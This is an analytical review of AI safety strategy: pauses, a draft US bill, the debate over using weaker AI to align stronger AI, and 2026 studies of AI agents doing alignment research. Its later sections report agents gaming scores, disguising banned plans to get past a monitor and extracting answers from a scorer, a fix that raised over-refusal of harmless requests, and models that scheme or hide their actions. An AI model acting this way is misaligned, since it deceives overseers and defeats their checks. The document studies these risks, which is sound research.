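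These differences affect how long people should wait. Suppose the first year of delay cuts the risk by four percentage points, the second by two, the third by one, and so on, halving each time. With Bostrom's figure of 2.5%, the delay should last one year. With 0.75% it should last three, and with 0.1%, six. The fourth, fifth and sixth years together would cut the risk by less than one point, so the disagreement matters less than one would expect from the different lengths.

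In the model, gained time can also be worth very little. If nobody has a productive way to use a year, the risk barely falls, and the delay does more harm than good. Carlsmith therefore criticises proposals to keep a pause in place until there is something like a formal proof of safety, because they don't account for whether another year of waiting would still help. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to earn permission to continue.

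### When rivals do not slow down

A developer that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead. If it is three months ahead, it can spend about three months on safety before a rival overtakes it. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The developer can keep slowing down after that and publish safety research for others to use, but the rival's systems still pose the danger it was trying to avoid.

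Raising the ceiling can gain time even when no developer has a lead, because rivals can adopt a better monitoring method, once it is published, without slowing down. But the world gains that time only if they adopt it, and a rival in a hurry may refuse a method that is expensive or makes its systems less useful. When rivals won't slow down, a cheap method that raises the ceiling a little could therefore be worth more than an expensive one that raises it a lot.

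Rivals may also be more willing to slow down than people assume. Carlsmith argues that AI competition may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

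Suppose a country values a future it leads at 100, a shared one at 70, one its rival leads at 40, and extinction at zero. If its rival goes slowly, going slowly is worth 63 on average and racing is worth 50, so it should go slowly too. If its rival races, racing is worth 33 and going slowly is worth 16, so it should race. This assumes that when both race, each is equally likely to finish first. Both countries going slowly and both racing are stable outcomes, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

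The result changes if the country's leaders don't believe in the danger. If they put the risk of extinction at 5% in every case, racing against a slow rival is worth 95 and going slowly together is worth 66.5. They would race whatever their rival did. Carlsmith recognises this problem and notes that such leaders might not even want an agreement. Persuading them that the danger is real could therefore gain more time than offering them better terms.

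Even willing countries would have to check on one another. Large computing clusters are relatively easy to monitor, because they need specialised chips from a few suppliers and a lot of electricity. Algorithmic improvements are much easier to hide. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped completely, a hidden project with 10% of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

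That estimate is now old. If AI-assisted research has cut the halving time to four months, for example, the same projects would catch up in about 13 and 27 months. Progress could also slow during a pause, since researchers need a lot of computing power to test new algorithms. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous systems for at least a few years, particularly if it tightened its limits over time. Faster progress in algorithms makes that look optimistic unless the coalition can find nearly all the hidden computing power.

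It would also have to decide when development could resume. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's confidential evidence of safety without passing it to competitors. An international inspectorate might employ people who were secretly working for a rival government, and the evidence could then speed up that government's hidden projects. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leading country would then give up its advantage.

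Carlsmith worries that strong international restraint could concentrate power in a single project or country, or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. He still thinks people should build the ability to slow down, and he is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements.

### A draft US law on the pace of AI

On 19 November 2026, US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, whose rules could slow frontier AI development directly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention limits on growth. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted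 News Service.

The draft includes such limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. It would allow CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to bounds on what they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

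If CAISI limited growth to one doubling a year, a ceiling at ten times current capability would last about 40 months instead of 12. To enforce this limit, CAISI would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game, and existing measures already have trouble keeping up with the best models. The limit wouldn't cover developers beyond the reach of US law, although it might make an American offer of a joint slowdown more credible.

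As of 4 December 2026, the Act was still a discussion draft, with Maloy as its only Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the latest rate, capability would grow 32-fold in that time, and the frontier would pass a ceiling at ten times current capability about six months before those measures took effect.

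## The case for and against using weaker AI to align stronger AI

The time that a limited method gains would be worth far more if AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. Bootstrapping means using AI systems that are safe enough to help make the next, more capable ones safe. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Limited methods can make some useful AI systems safe enough to work with.
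2. Those systems can greatly speed up safety research.
3. That research raises the capability ceiling of safety methods before frontier systems reach it.

If all three are true, developers can build a somewhat more capable system, use it in the same way, and repeat the process. Even a method with a low ceiling would then be valuable, because it would only have to last until its replacement was ready.

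Using weaker AI to align stronger AI, or bootstrapping, resembles how engineers developed precise machine tools. A workshop with a crude lathe can make the parts for a slightly better one, which can make the parts for a better one still. But the machinist can measure each new part and throw away the bad ones. Much of the dispute about bootstrapping is over whether people could also check alignment research done by AI and reject the bad work.

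### The alignment MVP

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made an early version of this argument in *alignment mvp* (2022). The title borrows the business term "minimum viable product" (MVP), the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike's MVP is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He reasoned that humans can solve only a tiny share of all problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment might not be within their reach. Building an AI that helps to find one is a less ambitious goal, and he thought it could still lead to a permanent solution. In a 2023 interview, he said that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, but that aligning the next generation of models was a substantially easier problem.

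OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever and gave it four years and a fifth of the company's computing resources. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team was to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Carlsmith later borrowed Leike's term in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, using it to mean safely automating alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. A developer that achieved this could do at least as well as with human labour alone, and much faster.

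People who discussed Leike's post disagreed about whether humans could tell good alignment research from bad. One commenter objected that selecting proposals that look promising to human reviewers also selects proposals that fool them. Another gave an example in which 2^200 texts would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals, but only 2^100 of them would work. A system that chose at random among the convincing texts would find a working proposal only once in 2^100 attempts, and choosing more convincing ones wouldn't improve those odds.

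A defender of the plan replied that the same objection applies to proposals that humans write. In mathematics and physics, people find it much easier to recognise good work than to produce it, and the defender expected alignment to be somewhere in the middle. A sceptic pointed to cryptography, where experts may have spent ten times as much effort learning to recognise a good cipher as designing the one now in general use, and still can't prove that it is secure.

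Leike himself thought people probably could not reject every bad proposal. He was more hopeful about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistants would find proposals easier to evaluate than to generate. Evaluation is also harder for some tasks than others. Researchers at Anthropic chose to automate work that they could score with objective benchmarks, partly because people are more likely to miss an automated researcher's errors when they have to rely on their own judgement.

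Leike has since grown more confident, writing in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He also lists worrying signs in earlier models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, including one that often hacked its tests and another that lied a lot.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes bootstrapping as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI speeds up AI research, which produces more capable AI. In the safety loop, developers use AI they can manage safely to improve their safety methods, which lets them manage more capable AI. Avoiding disaster requires the safety loop to either outpace the capabilities loop or help people restrain it.

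If AI speeds up capability research and safety research equally, the same amount of safety work gets done before the frontier reaches a method's ceiling. Suppose the frontier would normally reach that ceiling in eight months. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the frontier gets there in four months, but researchers still complete eight months' worth of safety work. If AI doubles the speed of capability research alone, they complete only four months' worth.

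The safety loop includes more than alignment research. Carlsmith suggests using AI to fix security flaws, watch for rogue AI activity, forecast risks, and help rivals negotiate and verify agreements. Some of these jobs may need less capable AI than alignment research does, so each could have its own sweet spot.

Carlsmith calls the region beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people depend on them choosing not to. He expects that developers who build superintelligent agents will have to enter this zone, because he doubts that restrictions alone can contain such agents. Work in the sweet spot therefore has to produce reliable ways of shaping AI systems' motivations.

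Carlsmith sees two fundamental ways this could fail, besides the possibility that there is no sweet spot. People may be unable to evaluate safety work well enough to get good work out of AI systems, and power-seeking systems may sabotage safety research while working honestly on capabilities. He also has practical worries, such as AI learning to automate capability research long before it can automate safety research. He still thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI help now, since the main alternative is sustained restraint, which he considers very hard to achieve.

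### Passing work to successive AIs

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer thinks human researchers should mostly leave the problem of superintelligence to their AI successors and concentrate on safely replacing themselves with AI systems. Those systems would align slightly more capable ones, which would do the same in turn, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

Clymer illustrated the idea with a hypothetical AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. Many copies of it would work together to build and check a simulation of Yudkowsky working for six months. The process would repeat, extending the simulated work to 12 months, then 24, and eventually many decades. Clymer doesn't expect developers to do exactly this, but he chose a specific scheme so that people could say where they disagreed.

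Clymer compares removing humans from the process with the oversight they could actually provide by then. If AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, they do about 20 years of one person's work every day. Human overseers could approve the work but couldn't follow it, and they can also leak secrets and make mistakes. Clymer therefore asks only whether the AI would be at least as safe as the people it replaced. It would have to match their skills, which developers could test much as they assess job applicants. It would also have to behave in use as it had in tests, which is harder to establish.

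Small steps don't help if some alignment disappears at each one. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, as one critic supposed, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and a 49% chance of surviving 35. The same multiplication limits chains of overseers.

Clymer thinks errors need not accumulate. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but goes over the edge after a hard enough one. If each generation of AI repairs the small faults the last step introduced, later steps could be safer than earlier ones. In the critic's example, if the 2% risk halved at every step, the total risk would stay below 4% however many steps there were. Clymer doesn't know whether alignment really works like this.

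Yudkowsky objected to the start of the chain, asking how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. His example was a foundation that wants an AI to point out that the foundation's forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong, when its judges always reward reassuring answers. Clymer replied that developers should train an AI to revise its opinions as the most reasonable people do, rather than to repeat the developers' current opinions, and then let it think for much longer than people could. That would avoid copying the judges' conclusions, but the judges would still need to recognise good reasoning in a field where they often can't recognise a good answer.

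Another critic asked what developers would do if they caught an early system planning to deceive them, since training it not to have such thoughts might only teach it to hide them. One suggestion was to keep the deception detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to discard a model and train another by a different method. This puts less pressure on models to fool the detector, although after enough attempts a deceptive model might pass by luck. Clymer agrees that preventing deception in the first systems is most of the work left for humans.

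### Deferring to AI

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt examines the final handover. He uses "deference" to mean that AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Humans would still decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern Earth, and the AIs would have to remain corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them.

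He thinks developers will find it increasingly hard to avoid deferring to AI, because people can't control sufficiently capable systems and a developer that insists on doing the thinking itself will fall behind. He considers a rushed handover hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but he thinks a rushed handover is probably the best option if no more time is available.

Greenblatt would hand over to AI systems that are only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy, at about the level of top human experts. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme, easier to oversee, and less able to take over. They would also do less damage if someone stole or misused them.

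More capable systems would work faster, but he doubts this would help much. In an invented example, people need three months to prepare the handover, and the AI then has a year's worth of human work to do. An AI working at 20 times human speed would finish in 18 days, while one at 500 times human speed would take less than a day. Choosing the faster AI shortens the whole process by only about 16%, because human preparation takes most of the time. The slower AI could also hand over to a faster one later if it judged that to be safe.

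However, there may be no suitable AI near the minimum capability needed for deference. Deference might require an AI that learns from limited experience as efficiently as the best human experts. Developers could train such an AI on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, which could quickly make it very superhuman. Greenblatt tentatively thinks AI could do the work without learning so efficiently.

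The AIs that take over the work don't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all three respects. An AI in the basin needs good judgment as well as good intentions. For example, it has to decide how quickly to advance capabilities, because a well-meaning AI could still build a successor that it didn't know how to align. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he thinks it may be very hard to reach.

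Staying in the basin would also take continuing effort. Greenblatt calls the ratio of this effort to the effort spent on advancing capabilities the "deference-goodness tax". The tax could be negligible if researchers had already found safety methods that scale. It could also be well over 100%, and he gives the example of spending ten times as much effort on staying in the basin as on capabilities. A developer could meet a tax of about 5% by devoting 5% of its research to this work, and a tax of 25% by devoting 20%. A tenfold tax would require 91%.

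In practice, the extra time a developer spends on safety reduces its lead over its rivals. The AIs could extend that lead by arranging agreements with them, or reduce the danger from rivals by giving them better safety methods.

Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of successfully managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though he puts a question mark after the figure. The estimate also assumes that the hardest parts have gone well. He assumes that the first AIs aren't scheming, although he says that preventing scheming is a large part of the difficulty. He also sets aside other problems that could make tests misleading, such as models recognising a test and behaving differently, or attackers tampering with the training data. Even without those problems, a good start requires AIs that work faithfully on open-ended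 tasks that nobody can check.

Greenblatt's optimism about what follows a handover is therefore weak evidence about the overall chance of success. Elsewhere, he put the chance of scheming at about 40% for AIs at this level if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI that isn't scheming has a 50% chance of being good enough in other ways. The chance of a good start is then 60% × 50%, or 30%, and multiplying by Greenblatt's 90% gives an overall chance of 27%. Effort before the handover could considerably raise the 60% and the 50%, which have much more room to improve than the 90%.

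### Whether useful AI would be too dangerous

Joe Rogero, a writer and editor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues at length against bootstrapping in *Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts published in October 2025. He began the series in response to reactions to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Outside MIRI, Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also rejects the idea that an "AI scientist" will solve AI safety.

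Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment and, if it were honest, would admit this. They say an AI that could solve it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment.

Rogero adds that an AI that could outperform top experts at AI research, and that matched today's models in speed and number of copies, might already be able to take over. Its work would require many subjective years of thinking about AI systems' motives, so he expects it to notice any conflict between its own goals and its developers'. He is about 70% confident that any amount of AI thinking that is enough to solve alignment would also be enough to defeat humanity, whether it came from one system or many copies.

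Clymer doesn't think aligning stronger AI requires a superhuman genius. He would start with AI agents that people can trust with year-long machine learning projects. Thousands of them might achieve more than any genius, and he sees no reason why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. A critic answered that an AI people could trust for a year would already be a solution to alignment, and that the Claude models of the time still cheated on one-hour programming tasks.

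Greenblatt accepts more of Rogero's argument. He agrees that AIs capable enough for full deference could, almost by definition, take over if they were misaligned. His plan relies on those AIs being aligned before people defer to them. To align them, people would use work done by weaker AIs under human control.

If Rogero is right, developers can't hand all alignment research over to AI while it is still too weak to rebel. They could still use weaker AI as an assistant, but its help would have to be enough to make the more capable AI trustworthy.

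*The Problem*, also from MIRI, argues that AI is unlikely to remain for long at the level of the best human scientists, so developers might not have long to use it for alignment research. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, whereas developers can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting more processors. Greenblatt answers that fast AI workers could do a great deal even in a few months.

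### Whether partial alignment helps

Rogero also rejects the idea that making AI somewhat more aligned allows developers to make it somewhat more capable. In his view, an AI is misaligned unless its main goal is to work out what people value and act on it. A misaligned AI could get more of what it wants by seizing power, so whether it does depends on how capable it is. Being 15% aligned instead of 10% would make no difference until after the takeover. He compares current training to putting stronger and stronger lids on a drum while the pressure inside keeps rising.

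He allows that an AI might be safe if it were extremely close to full alignment, or if it were both narrow and corrigible, but he thinks current methods can't produce either kind of AI.

Greenblatt's standard for alignment is less demanding. He wants an AI that really tries to do what people intend when they defer to it on safety research, even on tasks they can't check. It must not scheme and must accept correction, but it doesn't have to share human values so fully that people could let it decide the whole future.

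Greenblatt could defer to a wise and competent AI that reliably follows its developers' instructions and lets them correct it, even if it has no aims of its own for humanity's long-run future, because humans would still make the long-run decisions. Rogero doubts that such an AI is possible, and he argues in one post that aligning AI with people's intentions alone seems incoherent.

Greenblatt asked why Rogero assumed that the AI would have misaligned goals. Rogero replied that if developers knew how to build a powerful AI without misaligned goals, they wouldn't need it to solve alignment. His conclusion follows only if a method for aligning the first AI would also work on much more capable ones. Leike's proposal instead depends on people being able to find a method for aligning the first AI before they have one for its successors.

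They also start from different views of how aligned existing models are. Rogero calls today's language models badly misaligned. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most of them are "pretty well aligned". According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

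This trend would do little to change Rogero's mind. He thinks weak models are safe because they can't do enough harm, so their good behaviour doesn't show that they would remain safe with more power. It matters more to Greenblatt whether the trend continues up to the level at which he would defer to AIs, since he hopes they would take over the work from there.

### Whether developers would use the sweet spot

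Rogero expects leading developers to go past any sweet spot in pursuit of more capable systems. He thinks current priorities fairly closely match a scenario of Greenblatt's in which a company spends 5% of its resources on reducing takeover risk, beyond the safety work it has commercial reasons to do. He argues that if alignment is at least as hard as building capable AI, a company that puts most of its effort into capabilities will end up with a capable, misaligned system.

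With a 95–5 split, capability research gets 19 times as much effort as safety research. If the two problems were equally hard, AI would have to be 19 times as productive at safety research as at capability research for safety to keep pace. Rogero thinks alignment is probably much harder, so the advantage would have to be larger. Greenblatt suspects that a shortage of computing power would slow capability research more than alignment research, but Rogero doubts that this could offset the imbalance.

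In another discussion, Greenblatt gave an example in which a company has about three million years' worth of AI labour available per year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed. If the company used 20% of that labour for safety work, in two months it would get the equivalent of about eight years' work from 10,000 top experts. At 5%, it would get eight years' work from roughly 3,000. He acknowledged that each of these workers would have little computing power for experiments, though this would matter less for theoretical research.

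Greenblatt's example assumes that the AIs are already almost perfectly aligned with what the company wants. His opponent in the debate objected that this assumes the problem is already solved, and doubted that safety research has a feedback loop in the sense that capabilities research does. The opponent argued that safety research is at a permanent disadvantage, which each advance in AI seems likely to increase, so only a halt to development could plausibly give it an edge. Greenblatt answered that if his AIs would probably be fine once they existed, then the disagreement was about whether developers could build them.

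Greenblatt argues that more work on this approach would substantially reduce the risk, but he doesn't claim that developers are on a safe path. In his post on deference, he warns that companies may keep building more capable AI, possibly using safety as an excuse, while putting off deferring to it because that sounds scarier. He therefore favours a strong presumption against training AI to be much more capable than deference requires before deferring to it.

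This part of Rogero's case could be right even if he is wrong about how hard alignment is. A sweet spot is of little use to a company that uses nearly all its AI labour to move past it. But he is predicting what companies will choose to do, and regulation or an agreement between developers could change that.

### Whether human-level AI is much easier to align

In an exchange under one of Rogero's posts, Greenblatt agreed that humans would find it hard to align a wildly superhuman AI directly, but he thought it might be much easier to align one only just capable enough to take over the safety work. Rogero replied that nobody can reliably give specific goals to any AI, weak or strong. In his view, aligning even a weak AI thoroughly would require understanding minds so deeply that most of that understanding would also apply to superintelligence. If so, Leike's "minimum" product would require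 nearly all the work of a full solution.

There are good reasons to think human-level AI would be easier to align than superintelligence. People can follow more of its work, and Greenblatt points out that if the AI isn't scheming, developers can study its failures directly and try again. Clymer adds that its work would closely resemble its training tasks. Developers would train it on year-long research tasks and then give it similar ones, whereas a superintelligence would have powers unlike anything in its training.

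A critic of Clymer's doubted that such similarity would last along a chain of successors, because AI systems at different levels present different kinds of problems. For example, a technique that stops a model from making up answers does little to stop it from flattering people. The critic compared alignment to computer security, where engineers keep fixing flaws but new features introduce more. Another commenter compared alignment research to an excavation. Enough workers with shovels can clear any amount of sand, but if there is bedrock underneath, adding more of them won't help.

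The transition from human-level to superhuman AI may itself be dangerous. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they are doing. This supports the view that AI below that threshold is easier to align. But AIs just capable enough for Greenblatt's handover could already be at the threshold, because they would match top experts and work many times faster.

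Clymer thinks the question depends mostly on whether the first AIs that can compete with human researchers will scheme, and he thinks they might or might not. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, he calls AI takeover plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely.

His critic answered with a puzzle about the last digit of 139!, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139. The digit must be zero, because one of the numbers is 10, but someone who hasn't worked that out might consider every digit equally likely. The critic thought Yudkowsky had found similarly forceful reasoning about AI. Clymer replied that none of the arguments for doom are that simple or precise. Greenblatt is uncertain too. He would be sceptical of anyone who put the risk of this approach below 3%, but he sees no good argument that success would be very surprising.

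Before any handover, researchers can test part of this by giving AI systems research problems whose answers people already know, and seeing whether careful, honest work on easily checked problems carries over to harder ones. Greenblatt thinks tests of this general kind could show whether an AI is ready for one, as long as it isn't scheming.

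## How well AI systems do alignment research so far

Bootstrapping works only if AI systems can do useful alignment research. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published direct tests of this. Their AI agents were good at fixing bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can score. Models were much worse at judging which research is worth doing. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

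### Fixing ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to fix ten common failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could use public benchmarks for each failure to check whether a fix had worked.

A team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it on a leaderboard, where the other agents could see it and borrow the code. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours, and most teams tried 150 to 220 methods.

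The agents could use almost any training method and build their own data, but they could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Without the ban on copying, Opus 4.8 could have written good answers for the small model to imitate. Researchers would have learned little from that about how to align a model stronger than Opus 4.8, for which no better teacher exists.

The study's measure is "safety headroom closed", the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

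(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raises a score from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, so one weak result lowers the total sharply. Closing 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a total of 32%, where an ordinary average would give 55%.

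The table shows the best result for each failure, with figures from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper. Chen and colleagues also tried each of these methods on larger models, and the last column shows how much larger the biggest one was.

| Failure | What the model does | Headroom closed | Larger test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
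| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% | 3.7 times |
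| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | 2 times |

The agents' winning method for deception trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, using facts it had already given when asked neutrally. Training only on the false statements might have taught it to contradict everything.

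### Whether the fixes carry over

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid from the agents one benchmark that tested the same kind of failure in a different setting. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection, for example, required the model to use software tools. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers also ran audits in which another AI invented new scenarios and talked to the model for up to five turns. The fixed models behaved better in almost every case.

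The fixes carried over only because the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once. When a team working on prompt injection could see its score on just one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%).

Even with several benchmarks, higher scores stopped bringing better audit results past some point. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places on the leaderboard. On a scale where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The benchmarks may have measured only part of what the audit measured, or such small models may have been close to their best possible behaviour, but four methods are too few to tell.

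The fixes also made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on a standard instruction-following test fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in half the cases. The study's check for lost capability did not flag these drops because, with only 200 questions, it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The earlier version of the paper said the methods preserved general capability, and the final version says they "largely" did.

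### Tests on larger models

The agents developed the deception fix on a 2-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues then applied it to a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, and it still reduced deception on the hidden benchmark. The other nine methods also kept their gains on larger models. A method with a very low capability ceiling might have failed this test, so the result is mildly encouraging.

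The study tested only one 4.5-fold increase in model size, which is still far from a large capability gap. A thousandfold increase would take between four and five such steps. Researchers expect many safety methods to fail once a model can recognise tests or hide what it is doing, and a 9-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be good at either. The study's researchers also trained the larger model afresh with the same method. They did not test whether the fix lasts when a model goes through a lot of further reinforcement learning, which is how developers now add much of a model's capability.

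The agent doing the research was also far more capable than the models it was fixing. Bootstrapping eventually requires weaker models to align stronger ones, and Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

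The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Anthropic's leading models had been improving fast enough to close that gap in less than two months. The comparison also favours Sonnet 5, which was optimising for the same audit that produced the final scores, while Anthropic's own training presumably had many other goals.

Agents also spent a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of failure at once. Average audit scores fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger. On the smaller model, the top attempt did more than twice as well as the best one the researchers accepted, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which is an easy way to look safer. Most of the rejected attempts had the same fault.

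Wen and colleagues had AI agents research how to train strong models with weak ones. When they tried a method from this work on a production model, it did not clearly succeed. The method used the model's own preferences between pairs of answers to correct the labels, but those preferences were too weak to do this on production data. Wen and colleagues warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

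### Agents compared with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the headroom and the agents closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

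The comparison favored the agents, which could try something, look at the score and try again, while the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would still be about eight points too high. An error of that size could explain more than half of the difference on sycophancy, but little of the difference on jailbreaks.

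Chen and colleagues present the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Cost favours this arrangement, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they did not. On jailbreaks, agents that started from five different human ideas were mostly trying the same kind of method after about 20 attempts. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that nine agents improved much faster when each had a different research direction. These directions were deliberately vague, and the agents did much worse when given detailed ideas in advance. People may therefore help more by spreading agents across a field than by telling them exactly what to try, although the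 two studies used different problems.

### Cheating by the agents

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a banned plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result.

Wen and colleagues' agents were more inventive. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming problems, they ran the code to check whether it worked, although they were supposed to learn from the weak model's judgements. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions helped only when the researchers allowed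 about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

In both studies, the researchers knew what an honest solution would look like and could retest a suspicious method on new data. Cheating would be much harder to catch in research that has no score.

### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

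At first the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had given them scores at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs with a fairly clear favourite. Other researchers' scores matched this preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the favourite 60% of the time, and the other models were all close to chance.

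With 92 pairs, chance has a lot of room. The standard error of a guessing model's score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would have about a 95% chance of scoring between 40% and 60%, and roughly a 4% chance of matching Fable 5's score. But Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one matching that score. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

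Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and rose by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. The shortfall against human researchers is harder to attribute to chance, because the human estimate has a margin of error of about nine points and even its lower end is well above 60%.

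Models that were more capable in general did not clearly do better. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. However, the test has too few pairs to rank models reliably.

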